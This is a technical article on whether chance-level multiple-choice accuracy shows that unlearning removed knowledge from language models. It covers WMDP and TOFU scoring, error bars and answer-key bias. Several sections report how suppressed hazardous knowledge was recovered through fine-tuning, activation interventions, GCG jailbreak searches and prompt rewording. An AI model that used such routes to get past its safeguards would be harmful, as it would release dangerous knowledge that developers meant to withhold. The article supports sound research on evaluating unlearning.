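# Near-random accuracy on a forget set as evidence that a language model has lost knowledge

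## Forget sets and how a multiple-choice answer is scored

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. In a large language model, that knowledge may be facts about a private person, the text of a copyrighted book, or technical detail that would help someone build a weapon. Retraining a large model from scratch without the unwanted documents costs too much, so researchers adjust the trained model instead and then have to find out whether the adjustment worked. A common test is a set of multiple-choice questions on the unwanted subject. If the model used to answer most of them correctly and now does no better than guessing, researchers often take this as a sign that the knowledge is gone.

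Every unlearning task needs a forget set, the texts or questions that carry the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, the texts or questions on which the model's behaviour should not change. Many methods train on both at once. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) write the usual training objective as the sum of a forget loss and a retain loss, with a factor that balances them. The forget loss pushes the model away from its old behaviour on the forget set, and the retain loss preserves its behaviour elsewhere.

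A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Knowledge has been removed if the weights no longer hold it, so that it can return only if someone supplies it again. It has only been suppressed if the weights still hold it but the model does not show it under the test used. The model's answers can look the same in both cases. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, noted that an unlearned model might retain hazardous knowledge and refuse to answer. The difference matters most to a developer who publishes a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can train the model further and may bring suppressed knowledge back.

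### WMDP and TOFU

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li, Pan and their co-authors built the benchmark because existing tests of hazardous capability were private and covered only a few specific routes to harm, so outside researchers had nothing to measure unlearning against. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Because publishing truly dangerous facts would have defeated the purpose, the questions cover a proxy for hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that is a precursor to it, closely related to it or a component of it. The team also dropped any item that an expert flagged as sensitive.

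Each question has four options, one of them correct. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, give the make-up as 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, 3,668 in all. (One version of the WMDP paper counts 4,157 questions and presents an unlearning method named CUT. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 and presents RMU, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Both methods push a model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a chosen vector.)

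The forget set in this benchmark has two parts. The first is the running text that the method trains on, which consists of the PubMed papers that the question writers drew on for biology and passages collected from GitHub for cybersecurity. The second is the multiple-choice questions, which are used only for testing, so a fall in the score cannot come from training against the test items. Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability, and they used the chemistry questions only for measurement.

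*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), uses invented facts so that researchers can know what a model would be like without them. They can't know this for a real fact about viruses, because nobody can say exactly which of the trillions of words in the model's training data taught it that fact. Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write profiles of 200 fictional authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each, 4,000 in total. A researcher first fine-tunes a model on all the pairs (trains it further on this small collection), then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The remaining authors form the retain set. The case they had in mind was a private individual who appears in one Wikipedia article and wants the model to forget that article.

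In a trial run with 50 invented authors and a simple prompt, GPT-4 put most of the births between 1970 and 1980, especially in 1975, and filled the book titles with "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". A model could guess such details without having learned anything about the author. Maini and colleagues therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance and seeded the titles with words from real books. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. TOFU's questions require written answers, not multiple choice, and it measures forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with one that was not trained on the forgotten authors.

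### From logits to a mark

A language model does not tick a box. It reads a prompt and assigns a logit, an unnormalised score, to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of a word. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(t \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *z*ₜ is the logit of token *t*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program around the model writes a reply by picking a token (in the simplest setting, the most probable one), adding it to the prompt and running the model again. Anyone scoring a multiple-choice question has to decide which part of this process counts as the answer.

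In this example, both the composer and the question are made up. The question is "Which instrument did the composer Ilse Varnholt learn first?", and the options are A, viola; B, oboe; C, glass harmonica; and D, harp. The model was once trained on a biography that names the glass harmonica, and somebody has since tried to make it forget her. The prompt ends with "Answer:". The highest logit, 8, goes to the token "I", which would start the sentence "I am not sure." The table gives invented values for the four options.

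| Option | Logit of its letter | Probability of its text | Probability adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Viola | 3 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| B. Oboe | 5 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| C. Glass harmonica (correct) | 4 | 0.027 | 0.300 |
| D. Harp | 2 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Letter scoring takes the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D as the answer, whatever the model would have written. In the example that is B, the oboe, which is wrong. If "I" and the four letters were the only tokens in the vocabulary, "I" would have a probability of about 93% and the four letters together about 7%. If B and C swapped logits, the evaluator would mark the answer correct, even though the model would still reply "I am not sure."

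Li and colleagues score WMDP in this way. They also standardize the prompts with the lm-evaluation-harness, a shared testing tool, because language models are sensitive to prompt format. Gu and colleagues select the option with the highest predicted probability. When the candidates are the four letters, this gives the same answer as selecting the highest logit, because the softmax preserves the order of the logits.

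Output scoring reads the answer from what the model writes. The example model writes "I am not sure" and names no option, so it gets no credit unless the scorer assigns some. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-made version of the benchmark in an open collection of model tests, uses output scoring. Its prompt tells the model to reply with only "ANSWER:" and one of the four letters. The score depends on both whether the model names an option and whether that option is right. The answer rate is the share of questions on which the model names an option. If the answer rate is zero, the model scores 0% when empty replies get no credit and about 25% when the scorer fills them in at random, even though the model's behavior is the same in both cases.

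A third rule ignores the option letters. The evaluator appends the words of each option to the question and calculates the probability the model assigns to them, which is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose that "glass harmonica" breaks into three tokens with probabilities of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.9. The product is 0.027, so the rule selects "viola", a single token with a probability of 0.030. This multiplication nearly always lowers the scores of longer answers, so evaluators often correct for length by taking the *n*-th root of the probability of an answer with *n* tokens. The cube root of 0.027 is 0.3, so "glass harmonica" now scores ten times as high as "viola".

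The same weights and the same question have thus produced four different answers, which were an oboe, an admission of ignorance, a viola and a glass harmonica. Only the last is correct. Most of its lead comes from the ending of "harmonica", which follows almost automatically after "glass", so a correct choice under this scoring rule may reflect predictable spelling as much as memory of the fact.

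TOFU scores answers using the likelihood of their full text. For questions about the invented authors, it takes the probability of the reference answer and corrects it for length. It treats questions about real authors and general facts as multiple choice, and reports the correct option's probability divided by the total for all the options. Each of these questions therefore gets a score between zero and one rather than being marked right or wrong.

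A low likelihood is also limited as evidence, because it applies to only one wording of the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) show this in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* with a TOFU question about which language an invented author writes in. After negative preference optimisation, which trains the model to treat the forget-set answers as undesirable, the probability score for the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06. But the model still gave the fact it should have forgotten in a shorter sentence, "She mainly writes in English".

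### Utility and the near-random criterion

A model that can no longer produce coherent text would also do badly on questions about viruses. Researchers therefore use separate tests to measure utility, the abilities that unlearning should preserve. The usual test of general knowledge is MMLU, a collection of roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Li, Pan and their co-authors tested conversation with MT-Bench, which rates a model's replies over several turns.

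In their tests on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%. MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and MT-Bench from 7.33 to 7.20. A rival method, LLMU, left biology at 59.5% and still lowered MT-Bench to 1.00, so it damaged the model without making it forget much. Although CUT barely changed the MMLU average, accuracy fell steeply in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the forget set.

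The paper scores MMLU by the same letter rule as WMDP, and MT-Bench consists of ordinary conversation, so neither shows what the model writes when somebody asks it about material in the forget set.

The rule that connects the WMDP score to a verdict is the near-random criterion: unlearning has succeeded when forget-set accuracy is close to guessing. In symbols,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i = y_i\} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}$$

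where *N* is the number of forget-set questions, *ŷ*ᵢ is the option recorded for question *i*, *y*ᵢ is the correct option, and *k* is the number of options per question. The bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With four options the target is 25%, and how far from 25% still counts as close depends on the number of questions. The formula contains nothing about how the evaluator arrived at *ŷ*ᵢ, so letter scoring and output scoring can give the same model different verdicts.

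Researchers still apply the criterion in 2026. Gu and colleagues, who compare nine unlearning methods, write of their WMDP biology results that "we hope the ACC [accuracy] is close to 25%". Elsewhere in the paper, they treat lower accuracy as a sign of stronger unlearning. These two readings agree for scores above 25% but conflict for scores below it, because a model that is guessing can't reliably score worse than chance.

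Pan and Wang build the criterion of near-random accuracy into their scoring. Their system, ICCU, places a set of refusal rules in front of an unmodified model. On WMDP, the prompt offers a fifth option, E, for any question that matches a rule. When E gets the highest logit, the scorer replaces it with one of the four ordinary letters, drawn at random, so expected accuracy on those questions is 25%. Pan and Wang describe this chance level as the desired outcome. With Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, they tested a version that checks the rules and answers in a single step. Accuracy fell from 79.6% to 28.9% in biology, from 57.9% to 28.7% in cybersecurity and from 59.1% to 26.2% in chemistry, while MMLU accuracy went from 74.7% to 73.3%. ICCU leaves the model's weights unchanged, and Pan and Wang acknowledge among their limitations that the targeted knowledge is suppressed rather than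 erased.

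## What counts as random: error bars, answer keys and shortcuts

A guesser rarely scores exactly 25% on a four-option test. On 40 questions, one guesser might get 7 right and another 13. An evaluator therefore has to work out how far luck alone could have moved a score of 29% or 22% before interpreting it. Luck aside, a model can score 25% by ignoring the questions and picking the same letter every time, and a model that knows nothing about the subject can score well above 25%.

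### How far luck can move a score

Suppose that a guesser answers each question correctly with probability *p*, and count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average is then *p*, and the variance, which measures the spread around the average, is *p*(1 − *p*). If the guesses are independent, the number of correct answers on *n* questions has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Accuracy is that number divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error:

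$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, *p* is 0.25 and the standard error is 1.2 percentage points. A guesser scores within 1.96 standard errors of the average, between 22.6% and 27.4%, in about 95% of tests. The table gives the same calculation for other tests. The TOFU rows assume that someone has written one four-option question for each forgotten question-answer pair.

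| Four-option test | Questions | Standard error (points) | Range for 95% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 2 authors forgotten | 40 | 6.8 | 11.6% to 38.4% |
| TOFU, 10 authors forgotten | 200 | 3.1 | 19.0% to 31.0% |
| TOFU, 20 authors forgotten | 400 | 2.2 | 20.8% to 29.2% |
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 1.2 | 22.6% to 27.4% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 1,987 | 1.0 | 23.1% to 26.9% |

Published scores that are described as random often lie outside these ranges. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested three altered versions of Zephyr-7B on the biology questions, using letter scoring. The original model scored 64.4%. The version unlearned with RMU scored 29.9%, the one unlearned with negative preference optimisation scored 29.5%, and one trained to decline hazardous questions scored 27.9%. The RMU score is about four standard errors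 above chance, and someone guessing would score that high in fewer than one in 10,000 tests. Yet Łucki and colleagues write in their introduction that RMU can reduce accuracy on such benchmarks to random chance.

Both descriptions are defensible. The RMU model answered about 381 questions correctly, where a guesser would average 318. Luck doesn't plausibly explain a surplus of 63, but it is small compared with the original model's surplus of roughly 500. On a long test, a trace of remaining knowledge can push the score clearly above chance. A short test can fail to detect remaining knowledge. If a model still knows 6 of the 40 facts it was meant to forget and guesses the rest, it will average 36%, which is within the range for pure guessing.

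### Correcting for lucky guesses

Raw accuracy also makes unlearning look less thorough than it was, because it includes the questions that a model gets right by luck. Let *s* be the share of questions to which the model knows the answer, and suppose that it guesses evenly among the four options on all the others. Its expected accuracy *a* is then *s* + 0.25(1 − *s*). Solving for *s* gives the guess correction:

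$$s = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

For Zephyr-7B, the formula converts 64.4% accuracy into a known share of 52.5%, and the 29.9% accuracy after RMU into 6.5%. The known share therefore fell by seven eighths, although accuracy fell by only a little over half. Dividing by 0.75 also widens the error bars, so the known share after RMU could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports scores on this kind of scale, where an accuracy of 0.25 becomes zero.

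The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among all the options, which real models don't do exactly. If a model can rule out two wrong options on every question and guesses between the other two, it scores 50%, and the formula gives a known share of one third, although the model knows none of the answers outright. A model with false beliefs confidently picks wrong answers and scores below 25%, which gives a negative known share. The 6.5% is therefore better read as the share of answers that a model that fit this assumption would need to know to get the same score than as a count of facts.

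### Models that always pick the same letter

A model damaged by unlearning may lean towards one letter whatever the question. If it picks A every time, it is right exactly when A is the correct option, so its accuracy equals the share of the answer key that is A. More generally, let *q*ⱼ be the share of questions on which a model picks letter *j*, and *k*ⱼ the share of the key that is *j*. If the picks have no connection with the content of the questions, expected accuracy is

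$$a = \sum_{j} q_j k_j$$

With a balanced key, where every *k*ⱼ is 0.25, the expected score is 25% whichever letters the model prefers. With an unbalanced key, the score depends on those preferences. If A were correct on 40% of the questions, a model that always picked A would score 40%, and a model that always picked one of the other three letters would score 20% on average across the three. Chance error doesn't affect these scores, because the model makes the same picks every time the test is run.

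In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved correct answers in the WMDP biology questions from position A to position D and retested the same unlearned models. One model had been treated with GradDiff, which lowers the probability of forget-set text and raises that of retain-set text. Its accuracy fell from 24% to zero, although its weights had not changed. The paper reports this as a rise in unlearning from 76.0 to 100, because it measures unlearning as 100 minus percentage accuracy.

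Liao and colleagues explain that the unlearned models produce nearly identical gibberish for every input and lean strongly towards A. They add that correct answers "predominantly occupy position A", but this doesn't fit their own figures. If most correct answers had been at A, a model that always picked A would have scored over 50% before the change. A simpler explanation is that about 24% of the correct answers were at A, so the model scored 24%, then 0% once those answers had moved to D.

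The full results also suggest that some models may be picking the same letter every time. GradDiff and plain gradient ascent, which only lowers the probability of forget-set text, both score 0.7596 on biology, equivalent to 306 correct answers out of 1,273. On cybersecurity, these two methods and a third all score 0.7534. Matches to four decimal places would be very unlikely if the models guessed independently, but certain if they all gave the same letter throughout. Error bars don't expose this problem because 24% accuracy is well within the range for guessing, but counting how often each model picks each letter would.

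An evaluator can also remove the effect of the answer key by asking each question four times and shifting the options by one place each time. The correct answer then appears once at every letter, so a model that always picks A scores exactly 25%. The evaluator can be stricter and count a question as known only if the model gets it right in all four orders. A model that always picks A then scores zero, and one that guesses uniformly at random gets one question in 256 on average.

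### Scores below chance

On the scale that Liao and colleagues use, a perfect score is 100 and random guessing scores about 75. A developer who aims for 100 wants the model to get every question wrong, which wouldn't happen if the model simply didn't know the answers. On the WMDP biology questions, an accuracy of 10% would be more than twelve standard errors below chance. Once the evaluator has ruled out a preference for particular answer letters, an accuracy that low has two likely causes.

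The first is a low answer rate under output scoring. A model that names an option on 40% of four-option questions, guesses at random on those and gets no credit for the rest scores 10% on average.

The second cause is knowledge that the model uses to avoid the right option. To be wrong every time, however the options are arranged, a model has to distinguish the correct option from the others. Anyone who noticed the pattern could recover the answer by taking the option the model ranks last. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers this in its definition of success for models that take images as well as text. When the model has to choose, it should rank the target answer neither consistently first nor consistently last, since ranking it last "merely encodes reversible anti-knowledge".

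They still treat lower accuracy as better in their main results table. On one model, their method lowers accuracy on the forget set from 49.17% to 1.67%. The method also trains the model to say that it doesn't have the information, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model declined to answer or steered away from the correct option. The rank of the correct option is more informative. If a model is guessing among four options, the correct one comes first, second, third and last equally often. A model that isn't guessing can also score 25%, for example by ranking the correct option first on a quarter of the questions and last on the rest.

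The same applies to questions with only two possible answers. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) describes a test that turns each question into a series of yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a particular answer is correct. If the model has lost the fact, its prediction should be highly uncertain, or it should reply that it doesn't know. The test measures uncertainty as entropy, which is highest, at 1 bit, when "yes" and "no" are equally probable, and falls to about 0.08 bits for a 99:1 split. A confident "no" to the correct answer would count as wrong, but its low entropy would show that the model still treats that answer differently.

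Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how much unlearning lowers the probability of the right answer. Two small language models learned the birth cities of invented people, chosen from a list of twelve, and were then made to unlearn some of those people. For comparison, Kaleem trained versions that had never seen those people. All the unlearned models in the comparison chose the right city at most 15% of the time, against 8.3% for guessing. But they gave the right city a far lower probability than the never-taught versions did. The smallest average gap, for a model unlearned with RMU, was 8 nats, or a factor of about 3,000.

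Some of this drop is general damage. Negative preference optimisation lowered the log-probability of the right city by 10 to 17 nats even for people whom none of the models had learned about. For the people the models were supposed to forget, it fell by a further 8 to 10 nats in one model and 13 to 32 in the other. That extra drop shows that the unlearned models still responded differently to those people's names. It doesn't prove that they ranked the right city below the other eleven, because unlearning may have made every city less probable after those names.

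### Questions that give away their answers

A model that lacks the knowledge can also score above 25% if the options give the answer away. Suppose the options for the question about Ilse Varnholt's first instrument are "viola", "oboe", "harp" and "glass harmonica, which her aunt taught her before she entered the conservatory". A reader who has never heard of her would choose the last one. Test writers tend to put more detail into the correct option, and a language model trained on thousands of tests can learn to choose the most detailed one.

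The WMDP biology questions have this flaw. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always selecting the longest option gives 46% accuracy. This rule requires no biology, yet its accuracy is about 17 standard errors above chance, and applying the guess correction would imply that it knows 28% of the answers.

O'Brien and colleagues also showed three language models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 32B scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%. The models might have seen the benchmark during training, which is partly why the study included Llama 3.3, whose reported training data ends in December 2023, before the release of WMDP in March 2024. All three models chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.81%. If their correct answers had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180 questions, so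 they were probably responding to many of the same clues.

O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions and named the remaining 868 questions WMDP-Bio Robust. A guesser still averages 25% on this subset, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The team then tested three 6.9-billion-parameter models they had trained from scratch, one on ordinary data and two on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology.

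| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The unfiltered model scores almost ten points lower without the shortcut questions, so its score on the full test overstates its knowledge. But "shortcut" is a little misleading, because filtering lowered scores more on these questions (24 points with the strong filter) than on the robust ones (9 points). If surface clues such as length were all that mattered, removing biology documents should have made little difference to scores on them. Some of these questions are probably answerable because only one option is a true statement about biology, which a model trained on the subject can recognise without seeing the question. Dropping them therefore removes some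 evidence of real knowledge as well as surface clues.

Even on the robust questions, the models trained on filtered data score about 34%, roughly six standard errors above chance. They may have learned some of the material from documents that the filter missed, or from ordinary biology. Another test suggests that they gain much of this margin by comparing the options. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options and scored each answer separately by its likelihood, corrected for length. In this format, the same models scored at about chance.

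O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether filtering had only made the models less used to multiple-choice tests. Further training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, screened for hazardous biology, raised scores on the robust questions by only about two points for both the unfiltered and filtered models. The gap between them remained, and the researchers attributed it to a real lack of knowledge.

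A similar effect appears in TOFU, where the questions have no answer options to compare. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained without the forgotten authors still includes the target facts in a considerable share of its answers. The paper suggests that the remaining authors resemble the forgotten ones closely enough for the model to infer some details.

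A model that doesn't know the material but can use clues in the answer options would therefore probably score above 25% on the full WMDP biology test. The two models that had little chance to learn the material scored 40% and 41%, while Zephyr-7B scored 29.9% after RMU. The comparison is rough, because the models differ in their training and the filters may have let some documents through. But losing facts about biology wouldn't stop a model from preferring the longest option. If Zephyr-7B could use such clues before unlearning, RMU must have disrupted that ability too.

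## The argument from chance accuracy to removal

A chance score describes a model's answers, while removal is a claim about its weights. Anyone who infers removal from the score relies on three premises:

1. The questions are a fair sample of the targeted knowledge.
2. A model that holds the knowledge uses it when somebody asks.
3. The model's accuracy on the questions is at chance.

If a model with the knowledge would answer correctly, and this model only guesses, then its weights no longer hold the knowledge. This reasoning is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to reject a premise.

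Researchers draw the same conclusion from other measures of output. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) measures the probability a model assigns to the correct answers to questions about subjects such as the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. The paper treats a lower probability after unlearning as "demonstrating targeted knowledge removal".

An evaluator can check whether accuracy is at chance by calculating error bars and counting how often the model picks each answer letter. The other two premises are harder to establish.

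### How well the questions cover the knowledge

TOFU's questions can cover every fact the model learned about an invented author, but WMDP's questions cover only a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A low WMDP score is therefore evidence about the most dangerous knowledge only if that knowledge is correlated with the proxy.

Li and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B, before and after unlearning with CUT, using 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Each time, accuracy was similar to accuracy on the public questions. This is good evidence that accuracy on the public questions tracks accuracy on the more dangerous ones, and that CUT's effect extends beyond the published test. The check is coarse, though, because random guessing on 122 questions scores anywhere from about 17% to 33% in 95% of tests. It also can't distinguish removal from suppression,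 because the team scored both sets by the same letter rule, and a model that concealed its knowledge on the public questions would probably conceal it on the private ones.

An average can also hide knowledge of a narrow topic. In the edition of WMDP that presents CUT, one of the six biology topics accounts for 152 of the 1,520 questions. A model that knew a third of those 152 answers and guessed at everything else would score 27.5% overall, which is closer to chance than the 29.3% that Li and colleagues describe as near random.

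### Knowledge that a test fails to draw out

Li and colleagues wrote that models with a low WMDP score "likely lack the knowledge" needed to help with malicious use. They were explaining why they chose multiple-choice questions, and were referring to language models in general. The inference is reasonable for a model that nobody has altered. Developers usually want their models to do well on tests, so a model that does badly probably can't do better. In unlearning, however, the developer adjusts the method until the score falls, and suppressing knowledge can lower the score as effectively as removing it.

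Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, shows how little a chance score then does to separate the two. Let *C* be a chance score, *R* removal and *S* suppression:

$$\frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(S \mid C)} = \frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(C \mid S)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(S)}$$

Suppose a developer thinks a method has a 20% chance of removing the knowledge, a 40% chance of suppressing it and a 40% chance of doing neither. If removal and suppression always lead to a chance score, and nothing else does, then a chance score rules out the third possibility and leaves a one-third probability of removal and a two-thirds probability of suppression. On the full WMDP biology test, a chance score might even count against removal, because the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data still scored about 40%.

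Some recent experiments have detected suppression directly by testing for the same knowledge in different ways. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4% on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The same model's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. A developer who had tried only open-ended requests might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The paper concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts.

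Even the order of the options can affect whether an unlearned model answers correctly. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested this with LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text. The researchers first trained it on every question with the options in four different orders, so that it learned the content of the answers and not just their positions. They then applied unlearning to the questions with the options in their original order. On the ScienceQA question set, of the forget questions that the unlearned models got wrong in the original order, they got 25% right in every other order tested. For a model trained without the forget questions, the figure was only 6%. On the other question set, MMBench, the figures were 9% and 7%, so the effect doesn't appear everywhere.

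In other cases, the model still has the fact but has lost the sentence that usually states it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports an experiment with questions about invented authors, such as the full name of one born in Kuwait City. Unlearning strongly suppressed the model's usual answer. When the researchers gave the model the start of the answer sentence without the name, it usually gave the correct name, with a leakage score of about 0.9 out of 1.

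Unlearning can also make knowledge unreliable without eliminating it. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested a model on ten four-option questions, with the options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered about 227 of the 240 versions correctly before unlearning and 114 afterwards. The paper interprets this as a weaker ability to retrieve the information consistently. Ten questions are too few to show how common this is, but if the test had used only one order, that choice could have determined whether the model appeared to know the answer to a given question.

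An unaltered model's answers also do not always reflect the knowledge it contains. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) requires, among other things, that a model's written answers overlap with the reference text by less than 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.062 and 0.068 on two of the three topics before anyone had tried to remove its knowledge of them.

### The checks that the WMDP team added

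Li and colleagues conceded that accuracy "fails to assess whether knowledge has been fully removed", since a model might keep the knowledge and refuse to answer. They therefore used linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a question. If a model works out the right answer but does not output it, a probe may be able to recover the answer from those numbers.

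Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half, layer by layer. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the team concluded that CUT "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

The result counts against a simple kind of refusal, in which the model computes the answer as before and only the last step changes. But a probe reads activations, which depend on both the weights and how the model processes a particular prompt. CUT and RMU work by changing activations on hazardous text, so they can disrupt what the probe reads while leaving the knowledge in the weights. Łucki and colleagues later showed that this had happened with RMU. They raised the biology accuracy of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%, by intervening on its activations without changing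 its weights.

The adversarial test was smaller, using one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, both reworded so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. Li and colleagues then ran GCG, an automated search for text that overcomes a refusal when added to a prompt. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps. Against the CUT version, it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing.

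This striking contrast rests on two prompts and one attack. A search that could succeed on half of all such prompts would still fail on both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues called the experiment qualitative and its result a "signal" of resilience. Łucki and colleagues later reported that a stronger version of the attack raised the RMU model's biology accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%.

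The WMDP paper also contains evidence that unlearning did not remove the knowledge. In an appendix, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned version of Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr-7B is based, and its cybersecurity score recovered. They concluded that CUT doesn't protect models whose weights are public. According to the text, they fine-tuned on the retain corpus, which covers ordinary computing subjects such as databases and operating systems, but a figure caption says they used the forget set. The weights probably still held the knowledge if the retain corpus was used, whereas training on the forget set may have taught it again.

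They also warned that relying on WMDP alone could give "a false sense of model safety after unlearning", and suggested tests based on open-ended conversation. Their claim of removal was therefore more cautious than a chance score alone would suggest, but none of the three added checks could establish that the knowledge had been removed.

### A chance score from untouched weights

The clearest counterexample is a system that scores at chance without changing the model at all. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, place a classifier in front of the model. The classifier is a smaller language model trained to recognise prompts about the forgotten subject. If it doesn't flag a prompt, the main model receives it as usual. If it does, the system adds noise to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens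 at the model's input, and the model receives a spoiled question. The system is called ECO, for Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, and in symbols it works like this:

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} h(\mathrm{Corrupt}(e;\sigma);\,\theta_o) & \text{if } p(f \mid x) \geq \tau \\ h(e;\,\theta_o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *e* its embeddings and *h* the model. The classifier estimates *p*(*f* | *x*), the probability that the prompt falls within the forgotten subject, and the system adds noise of strength *σ* when this probability reaches the threshold *τ*. The original weights, *θ*ₒ, are the same in both lines.

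Liu and colleagues state the near-random criterion explicitly and add that the strength of the noise can be chosen to bring accuracy to the level of random guessing. They set that strength using Zephyr-7B and 100 practice questions written by GPT-4, then used the same setting for every other model. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Version | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
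|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.2% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 58.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 29.7% | 47.1% | 28.1% | 57.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | ECO | 24.7% | 26.5% | 24.4% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | Original | 76.5% | 57.4% | 48.9% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | ECO | 23.2% | 27.0% | 23.8% | 74.7% |

All six WMDP scores under ECO are within the range expected from guessing, while RMU's biology and cybersecurity scores are above it. By the near-random criterion, ECO did better than RMU even though only RMU changes the model's weights. But the model under ECO still has all the knowledge. If the operator switched off the classifier, Zephyr-7B would score 64.2% in biology again without further training. Accuracy is at chance on the same questions, so the argument fails at its premise that a model uses the knowledge it has when asked about it.

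ECO's noise garbles the question on its way into the model, so the model never really receives the question, but an evaluator who sees only prompts and answers can't tell. The interference can also happen inside the model, as it does with RMU.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ECO leaves the model intact. They aim for "weak unlearning", which means matching the outputs of a model that never saw the forget set. Such a model would be unlikely to give a stock refusal, so ECO corrupts the question instead of returning one.

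Łucki and colleagues left ECO out of their experiments, although they acknowledge that it had the best results on WMDP. In an appendix, they compare it to a safety filter that answers unethical requests with a fixed refusal, and argue that well-chosen noise only disguises the refusal. For language models, which memorise a great deal, they want a definition of unlearning that also considers the model's internals or what an attacker could recover.

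They also point out that attackers would target the classifier, which is much smaller than the model it protects. They sketch possible weaknesses but did not test them. Liu and colleagues had reported that their classifiers could catch jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards. It is therefore unclear how well the filter would withstand a determined attacker, but even a stronger filter would leave the knowledge in the weights.

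### What restricted access can justify

Many developers never publish their models' weights. People use the model through a chat page or an API and receive only text, sometimes with token probabilities. Such a developer can reasonably care more about what users can extract than about what the weights contain.

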